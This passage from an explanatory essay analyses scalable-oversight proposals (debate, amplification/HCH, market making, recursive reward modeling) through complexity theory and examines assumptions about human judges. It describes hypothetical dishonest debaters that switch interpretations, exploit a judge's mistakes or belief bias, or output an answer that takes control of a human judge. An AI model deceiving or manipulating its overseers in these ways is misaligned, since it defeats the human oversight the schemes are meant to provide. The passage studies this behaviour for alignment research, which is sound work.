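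### Questions that lead back to themselves

In these proofs, every question leads to questions about fewer steps or an earlier step, so every chain of questions ends. The definition of HCH does not guarantee this, because it requires only that the question-answering machine give the answer the person would give if they had the machine.

Suppose a person who is asked whether a bridge is safe puts the same question to a copy and repeats its answer. A machine that answers "yes" and one that answers "no" both satisfy the definition. If the person instead gives the opposite of the copy's answer, neither machine does. The entries for such questions in the table of answers would never be filled in, so the proof that weak HCH is contained in EXP assumes there are no loops. One way to rule out loops is to put a counter in every question and require each person to lower it before consulting a copy.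 This does not reduce the class, because a counter of polynomial length can start at an exponentially large number.

Loops can still be useful in training. In the amplification paper's task of finding the shortest path through a network, the algorithm answers "what is the first step on the path from x to y?" by asking the same question. It then gets a second suggestion, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever is closer to the goal. The current model answers the inner question, so the loop can improve a poor answer from one round to the next. HCH has no earlier version of itself to improve on, so anyone who wanted to use this strategy there would have to prove that every consistent set of answers is correct.

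### Pointers

Strong HCH lets messages contain pointers to texts too long for one person to read. A person can open a pointer, look at a small part of the text and pass the pointer on. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, describe a small version of this from their experiments with human debaters. A debater could number a passage and later refer to it by that number, and the judge could trust that the reference was correct.

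With pointers, the class becomes R, which contains every problem that some algorithm can solve given enough time and memory (the decidable problems). In his first post, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger represents a Turing machine's tape as two linked lists, one for each side of the head. Each item holds one symbol and pointers to its neighbours. A person reads the symbol under the head, changes it as the rule requires and gives the new state and pointers to a copy, which carries out the next step. This continues until the machine stops. Each step takes the same small amount of work whether the tape has ten cells or 10³⁰.

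Strong HCH cannot go beyond R, the class of problems a computer can decide, as long as every chain of questions ends, because a computer could then carry out the whole process. It therefore cannot solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. The proof that it reaches R also requires unlimited memory and pointers that nobody can tamper with. The human supervises neither, so the result mostly reflects how much storage the proof assumes.

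### Hubinger's two lists

Hubinger wanted to compare methods by how far beyond human ability they could go. A method reaches a class, or "accesses" it in his terms, only if every optimal model answers correctly. This rules out strategies like the one for the bridge, where one optimal model outputs "yes" and another outputs "no". As in Irving and colleagues' theorem, the human's strategy can differ from problem to problem.

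In amplification, a model is optimal if it always gives the answer that the human would give with the model's help. This must hold for all the subquestions as well as the questions people care about. Christiano and colleagues note that the designers must choose a broad enough set of training questions to cover every subquestion that comes up.

The first post's proof for weak HCH uses a single chain of people. Each person receives a snapshot of a machine with polynomial memory, works out one step and passes the new snapshot to a copy. Such a machine can run for an exponential number of steps, so the chain can be exponentially long. Halving would have given the same class with polynomial depth. The proof already allowed exponential depth, so the stronger result only required each person to consult several copies about single cells. The first post contained a proof of this kind for another method,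 market making, but Hubinger was not yet sure that it would carry over. He credits Sam Eisenstat with help on part of the later proof.

Market making is another of Hubinger's proposals. One model predicts what a human will conclude about a question, and an adversary looks for arguments that would change the prediction. Training is complete when no argument changes it. In the proof for EXP, the human accepts only arguments of a fixed form. For example, the adversary can argue that a cell contains a certain symbol at step 500 because the model predicts certain contents for step 499 and the machine's rule turns those contents into that symbol. If the model were right about the first 499 steps and wrong about step 500, the adversary could change the human's mind with such an argument. So if no argument changes the model's predictions, they must be correct at every step.

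*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) introduces recursive reward modeling. In plain reward modeling, a system learns to predict how a user would evaluate an agent's behaviour, and its predictions serve as the agent's reward. In the recursive version, agents trained on easier tasks help the user evaluate harder ones. For example, a user without time to read a whole fantasy novel could rely on agents that summarise the plot and check the spelling.

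Leike and colleagues compare only plain reward modeling to NP, because the agent proposes something and the user checks it. With one helper they write the task as ∃x ∀y, and with k levels as k alternating steps, which is a level of the polynomial hierarchy. They offer this as an analogy, without proof, and it fits best when the helper is a critic who looks for any flaw y in the proposal x. A helper who summarises a plot doesn't obviously correspond to "for all". Hubinger mistakenly writes that they proved that recursive reward modeling accesses NP, and adds that this understates its power.

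Leike and colleagues also point out that nearly every formal statement mathematicians care about has a finite number of alternating quantifiers, and take this as a sign that the method covers a very general range of tasks. But the quantifiers in their comparison with NP range only over texts of polynomial length. The comparison therefore does not cover the many mathematical statements about infinitely many numbers, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes".

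Hubinger raises recursive reward modeling to EXP by having the human work out their own answer with the model's help, then reward the model according to how close its answer is to theirs. The model's best strategy is then to give the answer that amplification would give, so every result about weak HCH carries over. He uses the same method for approval-based amplification, in which the model learns from the human's approval instead of copying the human's answers. Because the human produces an answer first, these proofs don't test the main idea behind reward modeling, that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one.

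The table gives both of Hubinger's lists:

| Method | 16 July 2020 | 22 July 2020 | Reason for the later class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | P | P | The model copies the human's own answers |
| Debate | PSPACE | PSPACE | The game has polynomial length |
| Amplification with weak HCH | PSPACE | EXP | People ask about one cell at one step |
| Approval-based amplification | PSPACE | EXP | The human rewards the answer that weak HCH would give |
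| Recursive reward modeling | PSPACE | EXP | The same; Leike and colleagues compared the version without recursion to NP |
| Market making | EXP | EXP | The adversary can expose the first wrong step |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | NEXP | Copies of a debater commit to an exponentially long witness |
| Amplification with strong HCH | R | R | Pointers give access to a tape of any length |
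| Market making with pointers | R | R | The same |

All the entries in the list are lower bounds that depend on limits the definitions set differently, so the list doesn't rank the methods. Amplification is above debate because its recursion may go exponentially deep, while a debate may have only polynomially many statements. Without the limit on statements, debate would also reach EXP, provided the judge had to read only a short summary of the current position.

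### How cross-examination reaches NEXP

Plain debate reaches only PSPACE because the judge must be able to read the transcript. Barnes and Christiano consider a computation whose snapshots are too long for the judge to read. A dishonest debater can then describe each snapshot only vaguely. When the honest debater attacks the first half of the computation, the dishonest one interprets the middle snapshot in a way that makes that half correct. When the honest debater attacks the second half, the dishonest one chooses a different interpretation. There may be exponentially many interpretations, too many for the honest debater to rule out one by one.

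The two researchers ran into the same problem in debates about physics. One question was about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice plus the air, and the dishonest debater could switch between the two depending on which part of the argument was attacked. The honest debater could not reliably explain the switch to the judge within the character limit.

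In cross-examination, the copy of the opponent comes from an earlier point in the debate, so it can't adapt its answer to what has happened since. The first section's example of a map with exponentially many countries shows why this leads to NEXP. Alice claims that three colours are enough. Nobody could read her whole colouring, but Bob can ask one copy of Alice for the colour of one country and another copy for the colour of its neighbour.

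If a valid colouring exists, all the copies can answer from it, and Bob will find no mistake. If none exists and the copies answer consistently, they must give two neighbours the same colour, and Bob shows them to the judge. If the copies answer inconsistently, Bob can ask about the same country several times and show the judge two different answers. In each case the judge reads only a few words.

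This also explains the difference between EXP and NEXP in the table. Weak HCH and cross-examination both rely on exponentially many answers, which no one sees in full. In weak HCH, the human's rule determines every answer, as long as there are no loops. In cross-examination, Alice may choose any answers that pass Bob's checks, just as an NP witness can be anything that passes the verifier's check.

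Bob can ask only a polynomial number of questions about an exponentially large map, so he must know in advance where Alice's colouring goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano assume that he does, because the debaters are copies of the same system and each knows everything the other knows. A dishonest Alice would therefore want her answers to match those of her own copies without Bob, who is also a copy, being able to predict them. Barnes and Christiano compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other and teammates must make the same move but can't coordinate privately. They suspect that such a game has no equilibrium. If so, there is no optimal play in the usual sense, and it isn't clear what the class NEXP would describe.

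Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "cross-examination" for a weaker method, described in the last section, in which Bob points to one faulty gate. Debates of this kind still reach only PSPACE. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists bringing cross-examination back into newer debate protocols as an open problem.

### Where debate and amplification differ

Irving and colleagues call debate and amplification only approximately equivalent. They divide amplification into three trained parts. An Answerer answers questions, a Questioner breaks a question into subquestions, and a Checker combines the answers. The Answerer corresponds to one of the debaters and the Checker to the judge. The Questioner takes the place of the other debater, but they are trained differently. The Questioner learns to copy the subquestions that people ask, while a debater learns to find the question that will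 expose a flaw in its opponent's argument.

This matters when a question has many possible answers. Suppose a traveller can choose among 1,000 destinations and the human can compare only two at a time. In debate, two statements are enough, as in the last section. In amplification, the human asks one copy for the best destination in the first half of the list and another for the best in the second half, then compares the two. Each copy splits its half in the same way, and the whole process takes ten levels and 999 comparisons. With 10³⁰ possible itineraries, amplification needs 100 levels, while debate still needs only two statements.

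Amplification with a fixed number of levels stays within P. With three levels below the top and up to 100 questions per person, the team has just over a million people, and a single computer could do all their work in polynomial time. A debate with two statements reaches Σ₂P, which contains NP. The two methods reach the same class only when the depth can grow with the length of the question.

Irving and colleagues suggest closing the gap by training the Questioner as an adversary that looks for subquestions that reveal inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers. Amplification would then no longer depend on people thinking of the right subquestion. Without that change, debate relies on the assumption that lying to a human judge is harder than arguging against a lie, while amplification relies on the slightly different assumption that lying is harder than questioning a lie when a human has to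 come up with the questions.

The feedback also differs. In amplification, the model gets a target for each question it answers, whereas in debate the judge decides who won the whole game and the debaters must learn through reinforcement learning which statements helped. Designers can change this in either direction, for example by also training debaters on statements written by people. But feedback on each step is harder for the human to give. Irving and colleagues point out that an amateur can see who won a game of Go without being able to tell which moves were mistakes.

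### The objection to simulating Turing machines

One objection to Hubinger's proofs is that nobody expects any of these methods to work by simulating a Turing machine. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, he says that he isn't a complexity theorist, and that he used Turing machines because he didn't feel confident enough about the standard hard problems for PSPACE and EXP. But the people in his proofs only look up a symbol and a rule and write down what comes next, so the proofs don't show whether people can break up a question that calls for judgement.

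Christiano and colleagues' example of such a question is how to choose between two designs for a public transport system. They divide it into questions about usefulness, cost and risk, then divide cost into construction, maintenance and effects on the city. Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones. Their outline goes three levels down. If questions like this never need more than a few levels, amplification stays in P and offers the same benefit as a large, well-organised team, which could still be considerable.

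The objection is strongest against the results for EXP and R, which need chains of questions as long as the computation. Training adds depth one level at a time, so it could conceivably reach 100 levels but not 10³⁰. The objection is weaker against the PSPACE result, which needs only polynomial depth and splits questions in ways people already use to delegate work, such as dividing a long process in the middle or a count into two halves. Debate's proof has the same advantage, because its debaters halve a disputed calculation until one step is left, as people do when they try to find exactly where they disagree.

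## What did the complexity classes add to the earlier blog posts?

Paul Christiano wrote about people consulting copies of themselves at least two years before the 2018 papers. His posts already contained the recursion behind amplification, and one came close to the argument that weak HCH reaches PSPACE. But *Implementing our considered judgment*, *Humans Consulting HCH* and *Capability amplification* don't name a complexity class. The classes mainly added a clear statement of what such a process could achieve with a perfect learner, and a reason to think two opponents could get similar results from one short argument.

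### What the earlier posts claimed

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, apparently his first post on the idea, Christiano describes a person who has a few days to answer a question. Questions and answers are computer files of at most one gigabyte. As in HCH, the person can ask a black box other questions, and it answers as they would.

In one of Christiano's examples, the person works out whether White can win a chess game by asking the black box about each position White could move to, and answers yes if White wins from at least one. The same method applies to every later position until the game is over. These questions alternate between "there is" and "for all" as a debate does, although Christiano did not describe them that way.

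Christiano also claims that the person could find the result of any computation that fits in a gigabyte of memory. The person carries out one step and asks the black box about the rest, as in Hubinger's first proof for weak HCH. A gigabyte holds 8 billion bits, so the computation could run for a number of steps with about 2.4 billion digits. Christiano had therefore already combined limited memory with almost unlimited time, as PSPACE does. The main thing missing was a memory limit that grows with the question. A fixed limit allows only finitely many questions, and complexity theory counts any finite set of questions as easy because a program could store all the answers.

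Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in January 2016, describes three versions that someone could build. A prediction algorithm could predict the human's answers, a reinforcement learner could try to earn the human's best evaluation, or traders in a market could bet on what the human would say. In each version, the human gets help from the system itself. Christiano saw that none of these systems could be more capable than the algorithm or traders behind it. He didn't know whether they would be as capable, but guessed that the reinforcement learner probably would be and the other two probably wouldn't. He also expected that a more guarded human would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests.

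Strong HCH came from another of his posts. According to Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, that post introduced pointers to the copies themselves. Each pointer refers to a copy at one moment in a conversation, so the human can return to that version and ask it something else. Debate later used the same device for cross-examination.

By October 2016, Christiano was asking which abilities people could reach by repeatedly improving a system that at first does nothing. In *Capability amplification*, he illustrates one improvement with a system that doesn't know whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, but does know that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. A person who asks for those two figures can work out the answer. He called a dividing line that repeated improvement cannot cross an "obstruction". The ideal result would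 be a method that reaches many abilities and an obstruction that proves it can't reach any others.

His worked example of an obstruction is close to an oracle argument. Suppose a person's brain turns any sequence of bits into an unpredictable yes or no, and the person has to hear the bits one per second. A procedure that lasts N seconds can't find the answer for a sequence of more than N bits, however many copies of the person take part.

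### Separating the supervisor's limit from the model's

Christiano's 2016 question about capability combined the limit on what a learner can discover with the limit on what a human's feedback can teach it. Irving and colleagues separated the two with a model in which supervision is the only limit. In this idealised model, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE and none outside it, which is the kind of matching pair of results that Christiano had asked for.

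The complexity classes made the problem clearer, but they didn't settle whether a real system trained through debate would be weaker than the same system trained directly. Irving and colleagues separately state the hope that debaters at equilibrium will be about as strong as AI trained without safety measures. Their theorem can't support that hope because it doesn't cover learners with limited abilities.

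Stating a limit also raises the issue of how a system should handle questions beyond it. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. Suppose a debate has room for 100 moves, and Alice says a certain game will take too long to settle. She then tries to prolong the game while Bob tries to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that Alice was wrong to plead ignorance. Christiano's first post draws this boundary only informally. It treats computations that are too large as empirical facts, like the exact weight of Mars, which nobody can find out by reflection alone.

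For HCH, the classes also clarified when the answers are computable. Christiano had described the endpoint of repeated amplification as uncomputable, whereas strong HCH can solve only problems that a computer can decide, provided every chain of questions ends. The difference comes from chains that never end. Suppose a person is asked whether a program will ever stop. If it has already stopped, they say yes. Otherwise they run it for one step and ask the previous version of the system about the rest, treating no answer as a no. After n rounds of amplification, the system is wrong only about programs that stop after more than about n steps. Only the limit of infinitely many rounds would be right about every program, and no computer can compute that limit.

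### The ladder of training methods

*Humans Consulting HCH* listed its training methods side by side, while Irving and colleagues ordered theirs by the number of statements the judge sees. They propose an experiment based on this order, which is to choose a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased and measure how the bias changes when debates go from one statement to two or three. The earlier posts had no comparable way to test how much each extra round helps.

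The ladder's correspondence between rounds and classes is a theorem, but its column of training methods is only a rough guide. "Reinforcement learning" describes how a system learns, not how many statements the judge sees. Developers could use reinforcement learning to train a single system to answer a long series of questions from the judge, and interactive proofs show that such a system is not always confined to NP.

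### Why one line of argument can be enough

The debate paper's most useful addition to the posts was its explanation of how a judge can ignore most of the tree. The judge can do this because a capable opponent chooses which branch to examine. The halving argument makes this explanation precise.

Irving and colleagues also tested part of the idea with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a neural network that saw only those pixels. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In debates with six pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if the liar won whenever the judge picked any wrong digit. This fits the theory, in which a short debate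 works because a debater can't change its claim in response to each attack. But the revealed pixels were always genuine, whereas statements in an ordinary argument can be false.

The method also requires that a single flaw be enough to defeat a claim. That works for a proof, but a conclusion that rests on several weak pieces of evidence may still hold if one of them fails. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the stated confidence was too high. They say this needs testing, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

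### A common measure for debate and amplification

Christiano already suspected in 2016 that assessing arguments and solving problems were closely related. In *Capability amplification*, he compares organising many people to solve a problem with quickly evaluating experts' arguments. He thought evaluation was probably only superficially easier, because people who can evaluate arguments can also work together to produce them.

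PSPACE turned this suspicion into a claim that others could check. The match is exact for teams of exponential size (see the previous section), but Hubinger later showed that it fails if the recursion can go deeper. Nobody could have found that exception while the claim was only that the two tasks felt equally hard. PSPACE is still a coarse measure because it ignores how much work the human does within polynomial time.

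### From a consistent answer to a winning strategy

The blog posts relied on an equilibrium before the papers did. Christiano defined considered judgment as a set of answers that further reflection would leave unchanged, and noted that at least one such set always exists if the answers can be random. For example, the person who always gives the opposite of a copy's answer about a bridge will say yes half the time if the copy does, so the two agree.

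Such a set of answers may still be terrible. Christiano imagined a virus-like answer V that makes anyone who reads it answer V to whatever question they are considering. A black box that always returned V would satisfy the definition. When the commenter cousin_it raised a similar problem under the 2018 reposting of *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano replied that people would have to rule out the bad solutions and shouldn't count on a method finding the right one by magic.

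Debate replaces this consistency condition with a contest. In a game where one player's win is the other's loss, every equilibrium has the same value, so if the true answer wins under optimal play, it wins in every equilibrium. This is a stronger guarantee than HCH offers when questions can loop, but it doesn't remove the danger from V. A dishonest debater could win with a statement that took control of a human judge. The theorem avoids this because its judge only runs a fixed check.

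The paper also says explicitly that developers would have to find the equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hope that self-play can get close to it and, separately, that training will be stable once it does. They worry that if training is unstable, debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to answer lies, and then lose to a liar.

### What the classes did not add

The results provided no evidence that people can break up real questions into smaller ones. OpenAI states this ability as an assumption in *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), its announcement of the amplification paper. In its example, a person divides the task of defending a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The first two parts are smaller than the original task, but the third could contain most of the difficulty. OpenAI also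 assumes that people can do the smallest tasks, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

Christiano had given a harder example in 2016. He asked whether a large team could write a very good textbook on general relativity if each person worked for only one day and none of them had ever encountered calculus. He wrote that this "sounds like a hard problem". If nobody can learn the theory in a day, the understanding has to be spread over many people, who must still explain it correctly in writing.

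In 2018 cousin_it asked what a team with ten levels could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that it could get from no calculus to roughly general relativity, at least with pointers, but added that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it replied that a day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus. A full team would have about 1.1 billion people and do three million years of work in total. Complexity classes can't settle the disagreement, because they describe how work grows with the length of the question, and this team has a fixed size.

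The classes also left open whether training preserves the human's intentions. Christiano's first post describes a predictor that correctly answers 99.999% of random questions. Almost all random questions are meaningless, so the predictor could still be wrong about every question anyone wants to ask. He proposed training it on the kinds of questions that arise while people answer other questions. The proofs avoid the problem by assuming that the model is optimal on all the questions that matter. Conventional training also can't aim directly at HCH because, as Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* points out, nobody can supply the scores that HCH itself would give.

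A proof specifies that the human follows a chosen strategy, but even a person with good intentions may not do so. *Epistemology of HCH* discusses an argument by Joe Collman about a judge who wants to do what is best for the world. Asked to pick the better answer to a minor question, the judge might favour a debater who ignores it and offers a cure for cancer. Similarly, a person in HCH might answer a more important question than the one they received.

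The results also did not show that people can debate values the way they debate sums. The judge can test the number at the end of a debate about primes, but a debate about two transport plans may end with the question of how much noise is acceptable for a faster journey, which has no agreed test. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions. They ask in particular whether an argument can move people away from moral feelings that were wrong to begin with.

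### Is a proof about ideal conditions informative?

Readers of Hubinger's first post in 2020 disagreed about how useful such proofs are. One commenter compared them to convergence proofs in reinforcement learning, which show that an algorithm would find the best behaviour given unlimited data and model capacity. Real systems never meet those conditions, but the commenter had much more faith in a practical algorithm if its designers had adapted it from one with such a proof.

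Another commenter saw no obvious connection between the mathematics and real AI. Sorting is in P, for example, but no human can sort a list of astronomical length. A program that prints a stored proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs in constant time, but that doesn't help anyone find the proof. AI may also be useful without crossing any boundary between classes. It might invent a fast way to calculate the efficiency of a wind turbine, a problem that was always in P but for which people hadn't yet written the program. People could need help supervising that work too, so this example is the strongest of the three objections to reading the classes as a scale of superhuman ability.

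A third objection was that showing the optimal models in these proofs would be safe doesn't establish that real models would be. The objection held that no one can build a machine that solves problems outside P, so no one can build the optimal models. That premise is too strong if taken literally, since computers routinely solve small cases of very hard problems, but real models still differ from optimal ones. Hubinger accepted the main point and concluded that developers need guarantees that also hold for models that aren't optimal. He described the proofs as something like analogies that help compare how powerful the proposals are in theory.

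The comparison with convergence proofs is fair up to a point. A designer who adapts a proven algorithm keeps most of it, but a developer who uses debate must replace the proof's judge with a person. *Epistemology of HCH* makes a similar point, that a human takes part in almost every step of HCH and that formalising "reasonable" or "cooperative" would be about as hard as formalising good judgement. The method of narrowing down a disagreement can still carry over, as can warnings about designs that fail even under ideal conditions, such as relying on a single AI system when the judge is an oracle. Christiano's posts on HCH could not have supplied such a warning.

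## What do the results assume about the judge, and do real judges fit?

The proof that debate reaches PSPACE replaces the human judge with an algorithm. It assumes that the judge never makes a mistake, that the designer picks the judge to suit the problem, that the judge can work for a time polynomial in the length of the question, and that the facts the debaters show the judge are genuine. People don't automatically meet any of these conditions, and the result fails in a different way without each one.

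### A judge who makes one mistake

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, count the primes below 128 by repeated halving, and the judge wrongly believes that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13). There are 31, but Alice says 32, with 18 in the lower half and 14 in the upper half. The upper half contains 13, or 14 if 91 counts. In each later round, she adds the extra prime to whichever half contains 91. All her other counts are true, so Bob loses if he disputes one of them. If he keeps disputing the false count, the debate reaches 91 after seven rounds, and the judge rules for Alice. If Alice honestly said 31, she would lose, because Bob could also lead the debate to 91.

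Optimal play here correctly answers how many of the numbers the judge believes are prime, rather than how many are prime. The judge's average accuracy hardly matters, because perfect debaters would know every number the judge gets wrong. A judge who was wrong about one 100-bit number in a billion would be wrong about roughly 10²¹ of them.

Random slips do much less harm. The judge makes only one primality check, so a judge who gets 5% of such checks wrong at random gives the wrong verdict about 5% of the time, however long the debate was. Three judges who slip independently and vote by majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time, but voting wouldn't correct a mistake that all three share, such as believing that 91 is prime.

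In a real debate, Bob could point out that 91 is 7 × 13, so the judge's mistakes matter only if they persist after the best available explanation. But debaters can also use explanations to mislead the judge into new mistakes. Lechner and colleagues say that debate is commonly criticized for assuming an infallible judge, and they prove that a few wrong verdicts can cause many more errors in what debaters learn (see the next section).

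### A judge who was not chosen for the problem

In Irving and colleagues' theorem, the designer chooses a judge for each problem. A single judge who can put values into a formula would be enough for every problem in PSPACE. This is because each such problem has a fast program that turns any question into a quantified Boolean formula that is true exactly when the answer is yes. But someone would have to write that program, and nobody knows how to write one for a question such as which of two transport plans is better.

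A human judge gets instructions in ordinary language, and Irving and colleagues suggest this one: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The judge in the proof follows a much stricter rule, under which a debater who makes one false claim loses, however convincing the rest was. People may find this rule unnatural. In debating competitions, for example, debaters lose marks for leaving any of their opponent's arguments unanswered. Suppose Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. The judge may still believe the powerful one. Debaters trained with such a judge would learn to win by the rules the judge actually applies, not the ones in the proof.

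Sometimes a person can apply the strict rule without understanding the subject. In an example from the debate paper, two debaters argue about a long proof in category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. They agree on three statements:

1. A forgetful functor has the free functor from sets to groups as its left adjoint.
2. There is only one such forgetful functor.
3. No functor has more than one left adjoint.

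Alice says the first mistake in the proof is the next line, which states that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can still see that this line follows from the other three, and rule against her. She can't then blame an earlier line, because she has already said this is the first mistake. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy. They point out that much human reasoning uses concepts that nobody can formalise, so the judge can't always check an argument by its form alone.

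Later papers specify the judge's task more fully. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes provably correct debate protocols as rules that constrain the debaters and tell the human judge how to evaluate their arguments. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the verifier in some formal analyses is an efficient algorithm that needs only a few human judgements to catch a wrong claim. Software can then apply the strict rule, and the person answers only the questions that the software can't. This removes much of the mismatch between real judges and the judge the results assume, but the person's few answers must still be right.

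### A judge with fixed limits

Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* assumes that a human can reliably solve any problem in P and nothing beyond it. A commenter on the post objected that this doesn't describe people, because "Complexity classes impose scaling limits; humans have resource limits". The commenter's examples were that a person could solve any satisfiability puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, although satisfiability is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that is in P. At one multiplication a second, it would take more than 30,000 years.

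A polynomial-time judge may take longer on longer questions, with no upper limit, while a person has a fixed lifespan and reading speed. The theorem limits how fast the judge's work grows, but whether a person could do that work depends on the actual numbers. In the general proof, a debate about a computer with m bits of memory has a transcript of m(m + 1) bits, which is polynomial in m. If m is 1,000, the transcript has about a million bits. As ordinary text, that would take a person about an hour and a half to read at 250 words a minute. If m is a million, which is less memory than a cheap calculator may have, it would take about 160 years.

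Irving and colleagues also consider a judge who can follow only three statements at a time in a debate of 100 statements. In theory, this judge is as good as any other, because the debaters can repeat whatever later rounds will need, and the judge rules against the first one who breaks a rule or repeats something incorrectly. In the prime-counting debate, for example, each round makes sense alone if Alice repeats the disputed range and count before she splits them. An amateur can judge a professional game of Go in a similar way, by checking that each move is legal and counting the score at the end.

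*AI safety via debate* acknowledges that people may make more mistakes when they judge a debate by checking groups of three consecutive statements. A debate of 100 statements contains 98 such groups. A judge with a 1% chance of error on each group has only a 37% chance of checking all of them correctly. It would be safer to have the debaters point to the one place the judge needs to check.

### How little the judge needs to read

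"Debate is efficient with your time", published by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in February 2026, works out the limits of this idea. It defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits the judge must read to decide it correctly, provided the honest debater plays well. The judge can read bits from the question or the transcript, choosing each one based on those already read. The transcript can have any length.

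Their main theorem is that a judge who reads O(log n) bits, at most a constant times the logarithm of the question's length n, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is like PSPACE, except that the computer also gets an advice text of polynomial length, which depends only on the question's length.

The earlier example of a circuit with a million gates shows why O(log n) bits are enough. For questions of length n, a polynomial-time judge's decision procedure is a circuit with m gates, where m is polynomial in n. Once Alice has recorded every gate's output and Bob has named a faulty gate, the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits. If m is n³, for example, log₂ m is 3 log₂ n, so the total is O(log n).

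The proof of the other direction starts with a judge who reads at most ℓ bits. Each bit has two possible values, so the judge's choices form a tree with fewer than 2^ℓ places to look. If ℓ is 3 log₂ n, for example, then 2^ℓ is n³. The debaters can skip every round outside these places, because the judge will never read it. The honest debater imagines some reply in the skipped round and continues from there. The remaining debate has polynomial length. A table of polynomial length can list where the judge looks next in each case and what verdict to give, and this table is the advice.

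The same counting shows that the judge can't get by with reading many fewer bits. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, then 2^ℓ must be at least n, so the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. A judge who flips coins and is wrong up to a third of the time must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

The number of queries that Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method needs depends on the size of the judge's circuit. They write that a question of a million bits needs "only around 20 queries", however hard the problem is, but 20 is log₂ of a million, which is the minimum. With n³ gates, the method needs 63 bits, which is still only about as much information as eight typed letters.

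But the number of bits is a poor measure of human effort. Checking that an "and" gate with inputs 1 and 0 should output 0 takes a moment, while a lawyer's opinion on whether a contract is fair, which is also one bit, may take a week. The method also requires Alice to write down the outputs of the gates in a complete circuit for the judge's decision, and nobody has such a circuit for a person's opinion of a transport plan.

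Reading so little also makes the judge's mistakes more serious. A judge who misreads one of the bits that identify the gate will check the wrong gate, probably find nothing wrong with it and rule for Alice. The count also covers only a single debate, while training requires a very large number. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the judge's verdicts so that people need to judge only some debates, but then the model's errors matter too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list several of these issues as open problems, including judges whose workings are opaque and judges who must consult people about values. They also ask whether debates between real language models would need as few queries as the theory predicts.

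### Facts that nobody can fake

In the formula H(q, x, y), the judge reads the question q directly. When q is too large to read, such as a huge photograph or the whole internet, the debaters show the judge small parts of it. Irving and colleagues write that debate works only if these parts are genuine. If two debaters have seen a coin land and disagree about the result, no argument can help a judge who can't see the coin.

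A judge may need very little real evidence to decide correctly. Irving and colleagues built a website for a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and try to convince a judge, who can't see it, which animal it shows. Each player can reveal one pixel. Alice might truthfully say that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says that it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal that pixel, so if he doesn't, the judge can assume that she is telling the truth.

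The researchers played this game only informally, but they found lying extremely hard once the players knew what they were doing. In most real disputes, documents and measurements have to take the place of the pixel, and the judge needs a way to know that a debater hasn't invented them.

### Is there a threshold of judge performance?

Irving and colleagues write that the PSPACE argument "indicates that there is some threshold of judge performance" above which debate is limited in practice only by the capacity of the models. They leave open whether people are above it.

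Beyond a very low level of ability, a more able judge doesn't help debate reach a larger class. A judge who can check one logic gate is enough for all of PSPACE, as long as the debate can have polynomially many rounds. Even a judge who could solve every PSPACE problem alone would not extend the class, because a computer with polynomial memory could still search the whole game and do the judge's work at the end of each line of play.

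If performance means reliability, the theorem doesn't support the claim, because it covers only judges who make no mistakes. The prime-counting example also shows that no average accuracy below 100% is enough, since a judge who is wrong about even one number will get the wrong total.

There is a threshold under a much stronger condition. Suppose the judge is right at least 60% of the time on every possible check, and repeated verdicts are independent. A majority of about 130 verdicts would then be wrong less than 1% of the time. But accuracy may be below 50% on a question where most people share a misconception, and more votes would then make the wrong verdict more likely.

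Irving and colleagues' main worry about human judges is belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by whether it fits one's existing beliefs instead of whether it is logically valid. Suppose Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Bob's refutation may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Since the debate follows only one line of argument, Bob may never get to defend that premise.

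The paper suggests several remedies, such as taking majority votes, giving more weight to better judges, and identifying the questions that people can't judge well. It also notes that optimal debaters would try to influence the judge's belief bias, which would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to increase, and do harm otherwise. Which is easier depends on human psychology, so only experiments can settle it.

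### Experiments with human judges

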